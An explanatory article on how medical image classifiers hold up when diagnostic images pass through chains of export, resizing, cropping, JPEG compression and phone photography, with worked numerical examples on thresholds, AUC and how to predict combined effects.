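# Robustness of medical image classifiers to combined real-world image degradations

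## How a diagnostic image reaches a classifier

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a diagnostic image, such as a chest radiograph or a mammogram, and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of images with known diagnoses. Before an image reaches the classifier, people and software sharpen, crop, shrink and compress it, and sometimes photograph it off a screen. Such a change is a distortion if it leaves the patient's true diagnosis unchanged, and two or more distortions in a stated order make a chain. Robustness is how well the classifier's results hold up under these changes. Most robustness tests apply exactly one distortion to each image, although most images in practice have been through a chain.

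A chest radiograph of a patient with suspected pneumonia may reach the classifier over the hospital's own network, or a doctor may send it from a phone.

### The hospital route

The X-ray detector produces an array of raw values that is unsuitable for a radiologist to read. Software in the machine, controlled by the manufacturer, first corrects for the characteristics of the detector. It then adjusts the light and dark regions, raises the contrast of fine detail, restores blurred edges and reduces noise. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the worldwide standard for storing and transmitting medical images, labels an image "for processing" before this second stage and "for presentation" after it. *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022), published by NEMA, the trade association behind DICOM, leaves the second stage to each manufacturer on the ground that detectors and algorithms are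 too diverse to standardise. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026b* (2026) keeps the same two classes of image. Two machines can therefore produce rather different images of the same chest before anyone handles the file.

The machine then writes a DICOM file, which holds the pixels and a header of patient details, acquisition settings and image dimensions, and sends it to the hospital's archive. The hospital decides whether to keep the file as it came or compress it to save space. *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports that several clinical organisations do compress their images.

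Many classifiers cannot read a DICOM file directly, so hospital staff or the classifier's developer must export it to an ordinary picture format. The export changes the image considerably. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024) describe exporting 377,110 chest radiographs for public use. They subtracted the lowest pixel value in each image, scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and inverted the image where the header required it. They then equalised the histogram, shifting the pixel values until every brightness occurred about equally often, and saved the result as a JPEG at quality 95. JPEG is a lossy format, meaning it discards some detail to make the file smaller.

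A 12-bit radiograph can hold 4,096 shades of grey and an 8-bit picture only 256. Losing shades can lower a classifier's performance. In *WindowNet*, a 2023 chest X-ray study, the average AUC (a measure of ranking, explained below) was 0.772 with the full range of shades and 0.759 with the reduced one. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reported in December 2025 that exporting images at 8 bits had lowered validation performance and that exporting at 16 bits recovered the loss. Export also removes the header, according to *Automatic classification of medical image modality and anatomical location*. Later software then cannot look up, for instance, whether the pixel values need inverting.

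The developer controls the last step. A typical neural network accepts images of one fixed size, so its own software crops or shrinks whatever arrives. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cropped the scaphoid (a small bone at the base of the thumb) from wrist radiographs 1,000 to 1,600 pixels wide and resized the crop to 240 × 240 pixels. Shrinking a whole chest radiograph from 2,000 × 2,000 to 256 × 256 pixels for a classifier leaves one pixel for every 61 in the original.

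### The telehealth route

Sometimes the doctor cannot get the DICOM file. Lin and colleagues mention emergency departments, remote consultations and staff without access rights as cases where people use a screenshot or a phone photograph instead. In much of the developing world there may be no digital file, because clinics there mostly work with film. The doctor photographs the film on a light box, or the image on a monitor.

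When users photograph a diagnostic image with a phone, they choose the angle, distance and lighting, usually without thinking of them as settings. *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) lists what a camera can add to a radiograph: glare, tilt, rotation, blur, uneven lighting, and moiré, a pattern of parallel lines that appears in photographs of computer screens. The phone's maker also affects the picture through the camera software that processes and saves it.

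The image then passes through a messaging app. XraySetu, a service that began in India during the COVID-19 pandemic, let doctors send a chest X-ray over WhatsApp and receive an automated report. Antony, Kakileti and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, found that WhatsApp compressed high-resolution chest X-rays by as much as 95%, although the images looked much the same to the eye. The app's owner controls the compression, and the sender can only choose between standard quality, which iDownloadBlog describes as the default, and HD. The HD option arrived in August 2023, and Laptop Mag's *You can send HD photos on WhatsApp now* notes that some compression remains even in HD.

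Software may shrink and compress the image again before upload. *Image Downsizing and Compression Impacts on AI-based Medical Image Classification* (Hung, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) considers this case for a remote clinic with a poor connection and a classifier in the cloud. The operator of the service decides how much to shrink and compress the image. The classifier then does its own resizing, as in the hospital. This resizing cannot restore detail lost earlier, and some of the glare or moiré will remain in the smaller image.

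The classifier's developer may control only the last step of the telehealth route. An app company can change its compression in an update without knowing that anyone sends radiographs through the app.

### From a score to a decision

The classifier's score is a number, say between 0 and 1. To act on it, a hospital needs a threshold, and the software flags patients who score at or above it. Developers usually fix the threshold using validation images before the classifier goes into use. The table shows 100 invented patients, 20 of them with pneumonia, and a threshold of 0.5. Its last two columns show the results for the same patients after their images are distorted.

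| | Original: flagged | Original: not flagged | Distorted: flagged | Distorted: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patients with pneumonia | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 80 patients without | 8 | 72 | 2 | 78 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients the classifier labels correctly, here 18 ill and 72 healthy patients out of 100, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags (18 of 20, or 90%), and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag (72 of 80, also 90%).

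The other two measures depend on the scores themselves. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the ill patient scores higher in 1,520 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual probabilities of illness. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the patients who score around 0.7 have pneumonia, and all 100 scores add up to about 20.

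Now suppose the distortion lowers every score by 30%, so that 0.90 becomes 0.63 and 0.60 becomes 0.42. AUC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the patients' scores, which stays the same. But the threshold stays at 0.5, so everyone who used to score between 0.5 and about 0.71 now falls below it. In the example, that is six ill patients and six healthy ones. Sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, and specificity rises to 97.5%. Calibration worsens, since the scores now add up to 14 although 20 patients are ill. Accuracy is still 90%. Someone who checked only accuracy and AUC would report that the distortion did no harm, even though the number of missed pneumonias rose from two to eight. The flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, is 12% and would have revealed the problem.

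Actual distortions are less regular than this and usually change the order of the images too, so AUC tends to move somewhat, but the same pattern appears in practice. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a threshold for a breast cancer classifier on images from one mammography scanner and then applied it to three others. The balance of sensitivity and specificity changed, although AUC carried over. On one scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection) was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 when the researchers remapped the scores to match the distribution on the original scanner, without retraining the model or using any new diagnoses. This remapping keeps the images in the same order, so the classifier had already been separating cancers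 from healthy breasts reasonably well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. On the other two scanners the index barely changed, because a reduction in one kind of error offset an increase in the other. Some of the researchers worked for a company that sells such software and had an interest in an inexpensive remedy, though that hardly affects the finding that the threshold was misplaced.

A high AUC on distorted images shows that the classifier still ranks images well, but it does not establish the error rates at a preset threshold. For example, *CheXpedition* (2020) reports an average AUC of 0.916 for phone photographs of chest X-rays, compared with 0.924 for the originals, but these averages do not show whether error rates at a preset threshold changed.

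Accuracy can also mislead, because two distortions that reduce it equally can cause different kinds of errors, which would affect a clinic quite differently. In the scaphoid study by Lin and colleagues, the model classified 589 of 640 clean wrist images correctly, compared with 500 after strong contrast enhancement and 500 when the images were screenshots from the image viewer ImageJ. The published rates imply that the model missed 26 fractures and raised 25 false alarms on the clean images, missed 134 and raised 6 on the enhanced images, and missed 35 and raised 105 on the screenshots.

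Whether an image's prediction changes depends largely on its margin, the distance between its score and the decision threshold. Lin and colleagues also tried a second way of converting 12-bit images to 8 bits. The resulting images were almost identical to the first set, and the model had a net loss of one correct answer in 640. The few predictions that changed were for images whose "fracture" and "no fracture" scores were already close.

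### Distortion, shift and attack

People use the word robustness for at least three problems, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

To apply a distortion, the tester alters an existing image. The patient, disease and exposure stay the same, so any difference between the classifier's scores for the original and altered images comes from the alteration.

A shift is a change in the patient population or in the scanner. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations with one threshold for all machines. Sensitivity was 90.5% and specificity 76.9% on Siemens devices, compared with 65.7% and 95.4% on Philips devices. Lowering the threshold for the Philips devices raised their sensitivity to 77.1%, so the threshold explains part of the gap. The Philips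 sensitivity figures are based on only 35 cancers. Different women were also examined on the different machines, so the study could not compare images of the same breast. After adjusting for age, breast density and several other factors, the researchers still found scores about ten points lower (out of 100) on the Philips devices, but adjustment controls for differences between patients less well than paired images would. Some cases fall between a shift and a distortion. Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened existing mammograms to simulate a manufacturer's software update, and the balance of errors changed abruptly. The sharpening is a distortion, but it represents a scanner change.

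In an adversarial attack, someone looks for an alteration that will make the classifier fail, often one too faint for the eye to notice. Lin and colleagues distinguish these attacks from random noise, which modern classifiers seem to withstand better. A messaging app compresses every picture the same way, without trying to fool a classifier. A classifier that copes with this compression may still be easily fooled by an attacker, and a successful attack shows little about how the classifier handles everyday compression. A tester can use the attacker's method to search for the most harmful crop or compression setting, but the result still concerns distortion rather than attack as long as every candidate is something a clinic or an app might really do.

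Distortions are the easiest of the three to test, since anyone with a set of diagnosed images can apply them one by one, but real images go through several in sequence. Even the "clean" images in the scaphoid study had already been converted to 8 bits, cropped and resized. When Lin and colleagues shrank the whole radiographs to a width of 600 pixels, accuracy was 81.7%. A screenshot from ImageJ at the same width, which adds the effects of the viewer's display and resampling to the loss of resolution, gave 78.1%, and one from another viewer, at 550 × 780 pixels, gave 82.8%. A developer who had tested only the resize would have overestimated accuracy on the first screenshot and slightly underestimated it on the second. These errors are small, but a screenshot involves few steps, and the telehealth route can add a camera, a messaging app and an upload. Testing each step alone may not show how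 the classifier will behave after all of them.

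## What cropping, resizing and compression do when chained

Each step in a chain takes in an image and returns another, so it is a function. Let x be the original radiograph, R a resize, J a JPEG save and f the classifier. Shrinking and then compressing gives J(R(x)), which is read from the inside out, and the classifier's score for that image is f(J(R(x))). The opposite order gives R(J(x)). In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) wrote out a whole image pipeline this way, as two resizes with a compression between them and a neural network at the end.

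Some pairs of steps give the same result in either order. Cropping an image and brightening every pixel by ten levels is one such pair, because brightening treats each pixel separately. Order does matter for cropping and contrast stretching. The MIMIC-CXR-JPG export scales each radiograph from its darkest pixel to its brightest, so cropping out a bright metal marker before the export changes the value of nearly every remaining pixel, while cropping it out afterwards changes none of them.

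Order also matters when a step discards detail. If resizing turns images of a fractured wrist and an intact one into the same small image, no later step can restore the difference, so the classifier can't distinguish them.

### Resizing

For each pixel of the new image, resizing software finds the matching position in the old one and takes a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Resizing methods differ mainly in the weights. Nearest-neighbour resizing uses only the closest pixel, and area averaging weights all the pixels under the new one equally. Bilinear weights decrease linearly with distance. Bicubic and Lanczos weights follow a curve that dips below zero, which keeps edges sharper but can leave faint halos. When the software enlarges an image, many of the positions fall between old pixels, and it fills the gaps by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels but adds no detail.

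Shrinking an image can cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. For example, if a striped row of pixels has the values 0 100 0 100 0 100 0 100, keeping every second pixel gives either 0 0 0 0 (solid black) or 100 100 100 100 (solid white), depending on where the software starts. Averaging pairs gives 50 50 50 50, which also loses the stripes but keeps the right brightness. To avoid aliasing, the software has to average over an area about as wide as the new pixel, and that area contains more old pixels the more the image shrinks.

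In 2021 Parmar and colleagues found that Pillow, a common Python image library, widened its weights as the image shrank, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow by default did not. They shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels and compared the results using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how differently a neural network responds to two sets of images (0 for identical sets). The choice of library affected the output more than the choice between bilinear and bicubic resizing. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic versions were only 0.64 apart, while PyTorch's bilinear version was 4.36 away from Pillow's bicubic, compared with 7.43 for nearest-neighbour resizing.

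*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) also found rounding differences between Pillow and OpenCV, and reported that they were enough to cause some wrong predictions. These results are old, but the settings still vary. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), which compares the speed of image-loading software, ran several of its pipelines with antialiasing off.

Resizing can have a large effect on a small finding. In an image 350 mm and 2,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.14 mm, so a fracture line 0.5 mm wide spans about 3.6 pixels. After the image is resized to 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.56 mm and the line spans only about 0.32 of a pixel. If the software averages the original pixels properly, the line blends with the bone beside it and keeps at most about a third of its contrast. If the software takes the nearest pixel instead, it keeps only about one in every 11 along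 the row. A vertical line then has about a 32% chance of appearing at full contrast and otherwise disappears, while a slanted line may turn into a row of dots.

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that halving an image twice generally does not give the same result as shrinking it to a quarter in one step. Plain area averaging is an exception, since the average of two pair-averages is the average of all four pixels. With antialiased bilinear resizing, the results differ. A direct reduction to a quarter blends eight pixels of a row in the proportions 1 3 5 7 7 5 3 1, while two halvings blend ten in the proportions 1 3 6 10 12 12 10 6 3 1. A bright line one pixel wide, 80 levels above its surroundings and near the centre of the new pixel, ends up 17.5 levels above them after the direct reduction and 15 after the two halvings.

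Such differences can change predictions. Shocher shrank 50 everyday photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, both directly and in five steps, and ran standard classifiers on the results. For one classifier, ResNet-18, the share of predictions that differed between the two routes ranged from 2% with Pillow's Lanczos method to 34% with scikit-image's cubic method. The photographs had no labels, so these figures don't measure accuracy, and random noise as large as the differences between the images usually changed at least as many predictions. Classifiers of everyday photographs also choose among a thousand categories, many of them similar, so their predictions probably change more easily than a choice between fracture and no fracture. The experiment does show that the final size alone doesn't fully describe a resizing distortion.

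### Cropping

Cropping an image before resizing it can help the classifier. In the fracture example, if the image is first cropped to 80% of its width, the 224 pixels span 280 mm, or 1.25 mm each. The fracture line then takes up 0.4 of a pixel instead of 0.32, which raises its contrast after averaging by a quarter.

The benefit of cropping depends on whether it happens before or after resizing. Suppose the software resizes the whole image to 224 pixels, a user crops it to the middle 179, and the classifier's own software enlarges the crop to 224 again. The bones are now as large as if the image had been cropped first, but the fracture line lost two-thirds of its contrast in the first resize, and enlarging the crop does not restore it.

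Some developers crop on purpose for this reason. *Q-Former Autoencoder* (2025), which presents a system for finding abnormalities in medical images, used 512 × 512 images in which the liver filled only a small part. Resizing them to the model's 224 × 224 input size would have shrunk the liver further, so the developers cropped the images to the liver. When the crop was small enough, they placed it in the middle of a 224 × 224 canvas without resizing it. This method requires knowing where the liver is. A doctor cropping a phone picture may know that, but an automatic centre crop doesn't take the liver's position into account.

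Cropping can remove the finding itself, such as a small pneumothorax (air outside the lung) at the top of the chest, so that the image's label is no longer correct. It can also remove context, such as the width of the chest, which a reader uses to judge the size of the heart. After the classifier's own resize, a crop to 80% makes everything in the image 25% larger, so a network trained only on whole chests may classify a normal heart as enlarged.

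If the crop changes the proportions of the image, resizing it to a square also squashes the anatomy. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested this on ultrasound images from a cheap handheld probe. When the software resized images directly to the model's input shape, the model's estimates of head circumference were off by 49.45 mm on average, and all of them were too small. When the software padded the images to a square first, the average error was 16.59 mm. The error also varied more across five training runs with direct resizing, with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm compared with 0.57 mm for padding. Even with the best preprocessing, an almost sevenfold gap remained between the handheld probe and hospital machines. Because this model measured a length, squashed images might harm it more than they would a classifier that looks for a disease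 such as pneumonia.

A classifier can also fail on images of the right size if they were resized differently from the training images. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) gives an example from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images for comparing classifiers. The test images were 28 pixels wide, and the software enlarged them to 64. A network trained on images that were originally 64 pixels wide had a macro-F1 of 0.568 over 11 tasks. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes.) When the researchers enlarged the training images from 28 to 64 pixels in the same way, the score was 0.733. On the pneumonia task it rose from 0.734 to 0.922. The first network came from preliminary tests, so other settings may have differed too, but the increases were large and occurred on every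 task.

The test images in that comparison contained no more detail the second time, so much of the first network's poor performance came from a lack of training on such images rather than from lost information. Retraining can fix that, but it cannot recover a fracture line that the resize has averaged away.

### JPEG and JPEG 2000

Wallace (1991) named medical imaging among the many applications that needed a common compression format in *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard*. CCITT published the official text, *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images*, in 1992, and JPEG has remained in use since.

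A JPEG encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and handles each block separately. It first applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the block's 64 pixel values as amounts, called coefficients, of 64 fixed patterns ranging from a flat grey to a fine checkerboard. These steps lose almost no information, since the reverse transform would return the original pixels.

The loss comes from quantisation, which means rounding the coefficients. In the formula Ahumada and Watson give, the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies that number by the step size. With a step of 20, a coefficient of 33 becomes 2 and comes back as 40. With a step of 80, it becomes 0 and its pattern disappears from the block. Encoders normally use larger steps for finer patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive, so many coefficients become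 0, and long runs of zeros take up little space in the file. The quality setting scales the steps up or down. Parmar and colleagues point out that the encoder rounds coefficients to whole numbers even at quality 100.

A single row of pixels is enough to show what this does to a thin line. Let 0 0 0 80 0 0 0 0 be the brightness of eight pixels above a uniform background. The one-row version of the transform turns them into these coefficients, from the flat pattern on the left to the finest on the right:

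| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 28 | 8 | −37 | −22 | 28 | 33 | −15 | −39 |
| Step size | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After rounding | 20 | 0 | −40 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixels restored | −20 | 1 | 25 | 31 | 20 | 5 | −3 | −3 |

A narrow line is made up of coarse and fine patterns, so losing the fine ones distorts it. Here its peak falls from 80 to 31, its brightness spreads to the pixels on either side, and the pixel at the left end becomes darker than the background. The next block has different rounding errors, so heavily compressed JPEGs show a grid of squares. According to the documentation of libjpeg-turbo, a widely used JPEG library, a block at the lowest quality setting can hold only a single colour or a smooth gradient.

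JPEG 2000, a later format that the DICOM standard also accepts, uses wavelets instead of the blocks and cosine patterns. A wavelet transform splits the image into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size, then repeatedly splits the half-size version in the same way. The simplest wavelet uses pairs of pixels. For the row above, the pair averages are 0 40 0 0, and the detail is the difference of 80 within the second pair. If the encoder rounds that detail to zero, the row becomes 0 0 40 40 0 0 0 0, and the line is half as bright and twice as wide. JPEG 2000 itself uses longer, overlapping wavelets, so it has no 8-pixel grid. Hung and colleagues list its typical faults as blurring and ringing (faint ripples beside sharp edges).

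### Shrinking before or after compression

The same row shows why the order of shrinking and compression matters. In this simplified example, compression rounds pixel values directly to the nearest multiple of 100, and shrinking averages pairs of pixels.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then round | 0 40 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Round, then average | 0 0 0 100 0 0 0 0 | 0 50 0 0 |

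Averaging first lowers the line to 40, which then rounds to 0, so the line disappears. Rounding first raises the line to 100, and averaging that with 0 leaves it at 50. Either step alone preserves the line, at 40 after averaging or 100 after rounding, so testing the steps separately would not reveal that averaging and then rounding erases it. The difference between a chain's measured effect and the effect predicted from its parts is called the interaction.

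Rounding pixels is only a stand-in for JPEG, which rounds coefficients, but the one-row transform with steps of 20 and 80 behaves in much the same way. Compressing the row 0 0 0 80 0 0 0 0 and then averaging gives −9 28 12 −3, in which the line is still visible. Averaging first gives 0 40 0 0. Adding four background pixels to fill the block and then compressing turns this into 17 15 13 9, a smooth slope with no line.

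Measurements on real photographs are consistent with this. Parmar and colleagues shrank images of faces to 512 or 256 pixels, saved them as JPEGs and then resized both sets to 299 pixels for a neural network. At the same JPEG quality, compression changed the network's responses more for the 256-pixel images. Shrinking an image from 512 to 299 pixels averages out some of the compression errors, whereas enlarging it from 256 to 299 enlarges the errors too.

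These comparisons hold the step sizes or the quality setting fixed, which favours compressing first. A shrunk image has fewer pixels, so it can have finer steps at the same file size. In the rounding example, if pixels range from 0 to 255, eight pixels in steps of 100 have four possible values each, which takes 2 bits per pixel, or 16 bits in all. Four pixels in steps of 50 have six possible values each and need 3 bits per pixel, or 12 bits in all. With steps of 50, averaging first turns the line into 40 and rounding then moves it to 50. The line survives as well as it does when rounding comes first, and the file is smaller.

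Shrinking an image before compressing it often gives better results at the same file size. Bruckstein, Elad and Kimmel (2003), in *Down-Scaling for Better Transform Compression*, describe it as already known that, at very small file sizes, an image shrunk before JPEG compression looks better than a full-size one compressed to the same number of bits. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) starts from a similar finding about face images. Hung and colleagues found a benefit for a chest X-ray classifier but not for a brain tumour classifier. They suggest that the benefit comes from the size of the compression blocks relative to the picture. When an image's width and height are halved, one 8 × 8 block covers the area that four blocks covered before, so fewer block edges cut through the anatomy.

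Whether it is safer to resize an image before or after compressing it depends on whether file size or JPEG quality is fixed. A clinic with a slow connection has a limit on file size and may do well to shrink its images first. An app that always saves at the same JPEG quality will usually do less damage to a large image than to a small one, provided the classifier's software shrinks the image afterwards.

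### Compressing more than once

An image sent through telehealth may go through JPEG compression several times. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed JPEG Images* (2018) reports that social networks also decoded uploaded pictures and compressed them again with their own settings, and that some networks resized large pictures.

Resaving an unaltered JPEG with the same settings does little further harm, because its coefficients are already multiples of the step sizes and rounding leaves almost all of them unchanged. When the settings differ, the first save can change how the second one rounds. For example, a save with a step size of 45 rounds a coefficient of 29 to 45. If an earlier save with a step size of 20 has already rounded it to 20, the second save rounds it to 0. This removes a pattern that either save alone would have kept. An earlier save can also preserve a coefficient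 that would otherwise be lost. A step size of 70 rounds 31 to 0, but if a save with a step size of 20 first rounds it to 40, the second save rounds it to 70. The quality setting of the last save is therefore not enough to tell how much an image has lost.

A crop between two JPEG saves usually shifts the grid of 8×8 blocks, because the new grid starts at the corner of the cropped image. A crop at a random position has only a 1 in 64 chance of matching the old grid. Otherwise, the new blocks straddle the old ones, their coefficients are no longer multiples of the old quantization steps, and the second save loses more detail. The old block edges also become ordinary image content inside the new blocks. Resizing changes the spacing of those edges from eight pixels to four when the image is halved, and to 6.4 when it is reduced to 80%. *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional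 Neural Networks* (2017) found that a shifted grid tends to erase traces of the first compression. Double-compression detectors trained on matching grids did no better than chance on shifted ones.

Whether a shifted JPEG grid affects a classifier depends on what the classifier relies on. Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2020), in *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression*, cropped pictures either on the grid or at random positions and trained four kinds of network on them. All the pictures were JPEGs saved at quality 100, so their grids were practically invisible. When identifying camera models, networks trained on aligned crops reached at most 71% accuracy on randomly positioned ones, while accuracy was above 88% in every other combination. The position of the grid made no consistent difference for recognising objects or scenes.

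A classifier need not use the same evidence as a radiologist, so diagnosis may not belong with the second kind of task, even though radiologists diagnose by eye and nobody can identify a camera that way.

### Changes a reader cannot see

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether medical classifiers use nonrobust features. These are patterns that predict the diagnosis, but people cannot recognise them and tiny changes can reverse them.

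The researchers trained an ordinary network on each of five MedMNIST tasks, including pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a wrong class at random and altered the image until the network predicted that class. No pixel could change by more than 4 levels out of 255, so the image would have looked the same to a specialist. They labelled each altered image with its wrong class and trained a new network on these images alone. To a human, the new training set would look like the old one with random labels, and the only reliable link between image and label was in the fragile patterns.

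The new network still did well on unaltered test images with their correct labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 81.6% on the pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes, it was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. Medical images therefore contain fragile patterns that hold real information about the diagnosis.

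The researchers also trained networks to ignore such patterns by penalizing predictions that changed under tiny alterations. They compared these with ordinary networks on clean images and on MedMNIST-C, which adds visible distortions such as blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression to the test images. The table gives balanced accuracy for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

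| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, distorted | OctMNIST, clean | OctMNIST, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Penalised for fragility | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On most of the tasks, the ordinary networks were better on clean images and far worse on distorted ones, with pneumonia as the exception among the distorted sets. Networks trained only on fragile patterns also fell to slightly above chance on the distorted images, again except on pneumonia. The simplest explanation is that the distortions destroyed fragile patterns that the ordinary networks depended on. The comparison does not quite prove this, since the penalty may change a network in other ways. Mouton and colleagues used only one type of network and images 32 pixels wide, and they note that the gap might shrink if the ordinary networks were also trained on distorted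 images. Images this small show little fine anatomy, so a classifier that uses larger images may depend less on fragile patterns, or may find more of them.

The alterations made by Mouton and colleagues were about as small as those of everyday compression. Parmar and colleagues found that face photographs saved at JPEG quality 75 or above looked the same as the originals, and their figures imply a typical error of less than 3 levels out of 255 per pixel. But Mouton and colleagues' alterations were attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong answer. Most of JPEG's rounding errors will probably cancel out or have little effect on the classifier's output, so they are most likely to flip predictions with small margins. However, compression systematically removes fine, faint patterns first. If a classifier uses such patterns as evidence of disease, compression could lower its scores for many patients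 at once, even though a radiologist would see no difference between the original and compressed images.

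## When separate effects fail to predict the joint effect

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of clean images correctly, 90% after resizing alone and 88% after JPEG compression alone. Predicting its accuracy when both are applied in sequence requires a rule, or baseline, for combining the two results. The interaction is the measured accuracy after both steps minus the predicted accuracy. A negative interaction means that the sequence reduces accuracy more than predicted.

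### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline for joint accuracy subtracts both accuracy drops from the clean accuracy, which gives 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.07 = 0.83. Another multiplies the clean accuracy by the ratio of distorted to clean accuracy for each distortion, which gives 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) × (0.88/0.95), or about 0.834. The choice between them hardly matters when the distortions are this mild.

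The choice between subtracting and multiplying matters a great deal when the distortions are strong. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.60 under one distortion and to 0.55 under the other, subtracting both losses predicts a joint accuracy of 0.20, while multiplying the fractions retained predicts about 0.35. A measured accuracy of 0.28 would be eight points above the subtractive prediction and seven points below the multiplicative one. A tester using subtraction could therefore report that the distortions partly cancel, and one using multiplication that they make each other worse, without either making a mistake.

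Logistic regression, a common statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies changes in odds instead. In the first example, the odds of a correct answer are 19 to 1 on clean images, 9 to 1 after the resize and about 7.3 to 1 after compression. Multiplying 19 by 9/19 and by 7.3/19 gives about 3.5 to 1, or an accuracy of 0.78. A fourth baseline assumes that the chain does exactly as much harm as its more harmful step alone.

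| Baseline | Single results 0.90 and 0.88 | Single results 0.60 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the drops | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Multiply the retained fractions | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Take the worse single result | 0.88 | 0.55 |

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI models that handle several kinds of input at once, used a version of the last baseline. None of 29 combinations of corruptions made Gemini 3 Flash perform worse than the most harmful single corruption did, which was deleting words from the text. This test is lenient because a combination of mild corruptions could pass it and still do much more harm than its parts predict.

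Accuracy also has a floor, because guessing gives 0.50 when half the patients are ill. A prediction of 0.20 would therefore be far worse than guessing. One remedy is to multiply only the part of the accuracy above 0.50. The clean classifier is 0.45 above guessing, and the two distortions separately reduce that margin to 0.10 and 0.05, so the prediction for the chain is 0.51. The floor also affects single results. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tested 23 models on questions about degraded videos, often found larger drops on basic questions than on harder ones, and notes that low clean accuracy may leave less room to fall. The clean accuracy in a baseline should therefore come from the same images as the other results.

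### The margin model

Two distortions can have additive effects on a classifier's score and still interact in their effect on its predictions, because a prediction changes only when the score crosses the threshold. Many networks compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 on the converted score corresponds to zero on the unbounded score, and an image's margin is the distance of its unbounded score from zero.

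Suppose a resize and a JPEG save each remove 0.6 from every margin, and the classifier initially classifies every image correctly, with margins between 0.8 and 1.0. After either distortion alone, the margins are between 0.2 and 0.4, so testing each one separately would show no errors. After both, the margins are between −0.4 and −0.2, and every prediction is wrong. On the scale from 0 to 1, the score of an ill patient with an initial margin of 1.0 would fall from 0.73 to 0.60 after one distortion and to 0.45 after both.

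If the margins are instead spread evenly from 0 to 4, the error rates add. Each distortion alone causes errors on the 15% of images with margins below 0.6, and both together cause errors on the 30% with margins below 1.2. If all the margins are below 0.5, either distortion alone makes every prediction wrong, so the combined error rate is also 100%, whereas adding the separate rates would give 200%.

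On clean images, compression causes errors where the margin is between 0 and 0.6. After the resize, it causes new errors where the original margin was between 0.6 and 1.2. The chain causes more errors than subtraction predicts if the second range contains more images than the first. A good classifier often has few images close to its threshold, so mild distortions may cause few errors separately but many together.

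Both main baselines can fail badly, as the earlier example of 100 invented patients shows. In that example, lowering every score by 30% cut sensitivity from 90% to 60%. A second distortion of the same kind would leave each score at 49% of its original value (0.7 × 0.7), so even a score of 1.0 would fall below the threshold of 0.5. Sensitivity would be zero, whereas the subtraction baseline predicts 30% and the multiplication baseline predicts 40%. Accuracy would still be 80%, because the classifier would label all 80 healthy patients correctly.

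A tester can predict the joint effect better from the scores in the single tests than from the accuracies alone. For each image, the tester adds the two changes in score to the original score and checks whether the result crosses the threshold. This works as long as the second distortion changes the score by about the same amount whether or not the first has been applied.

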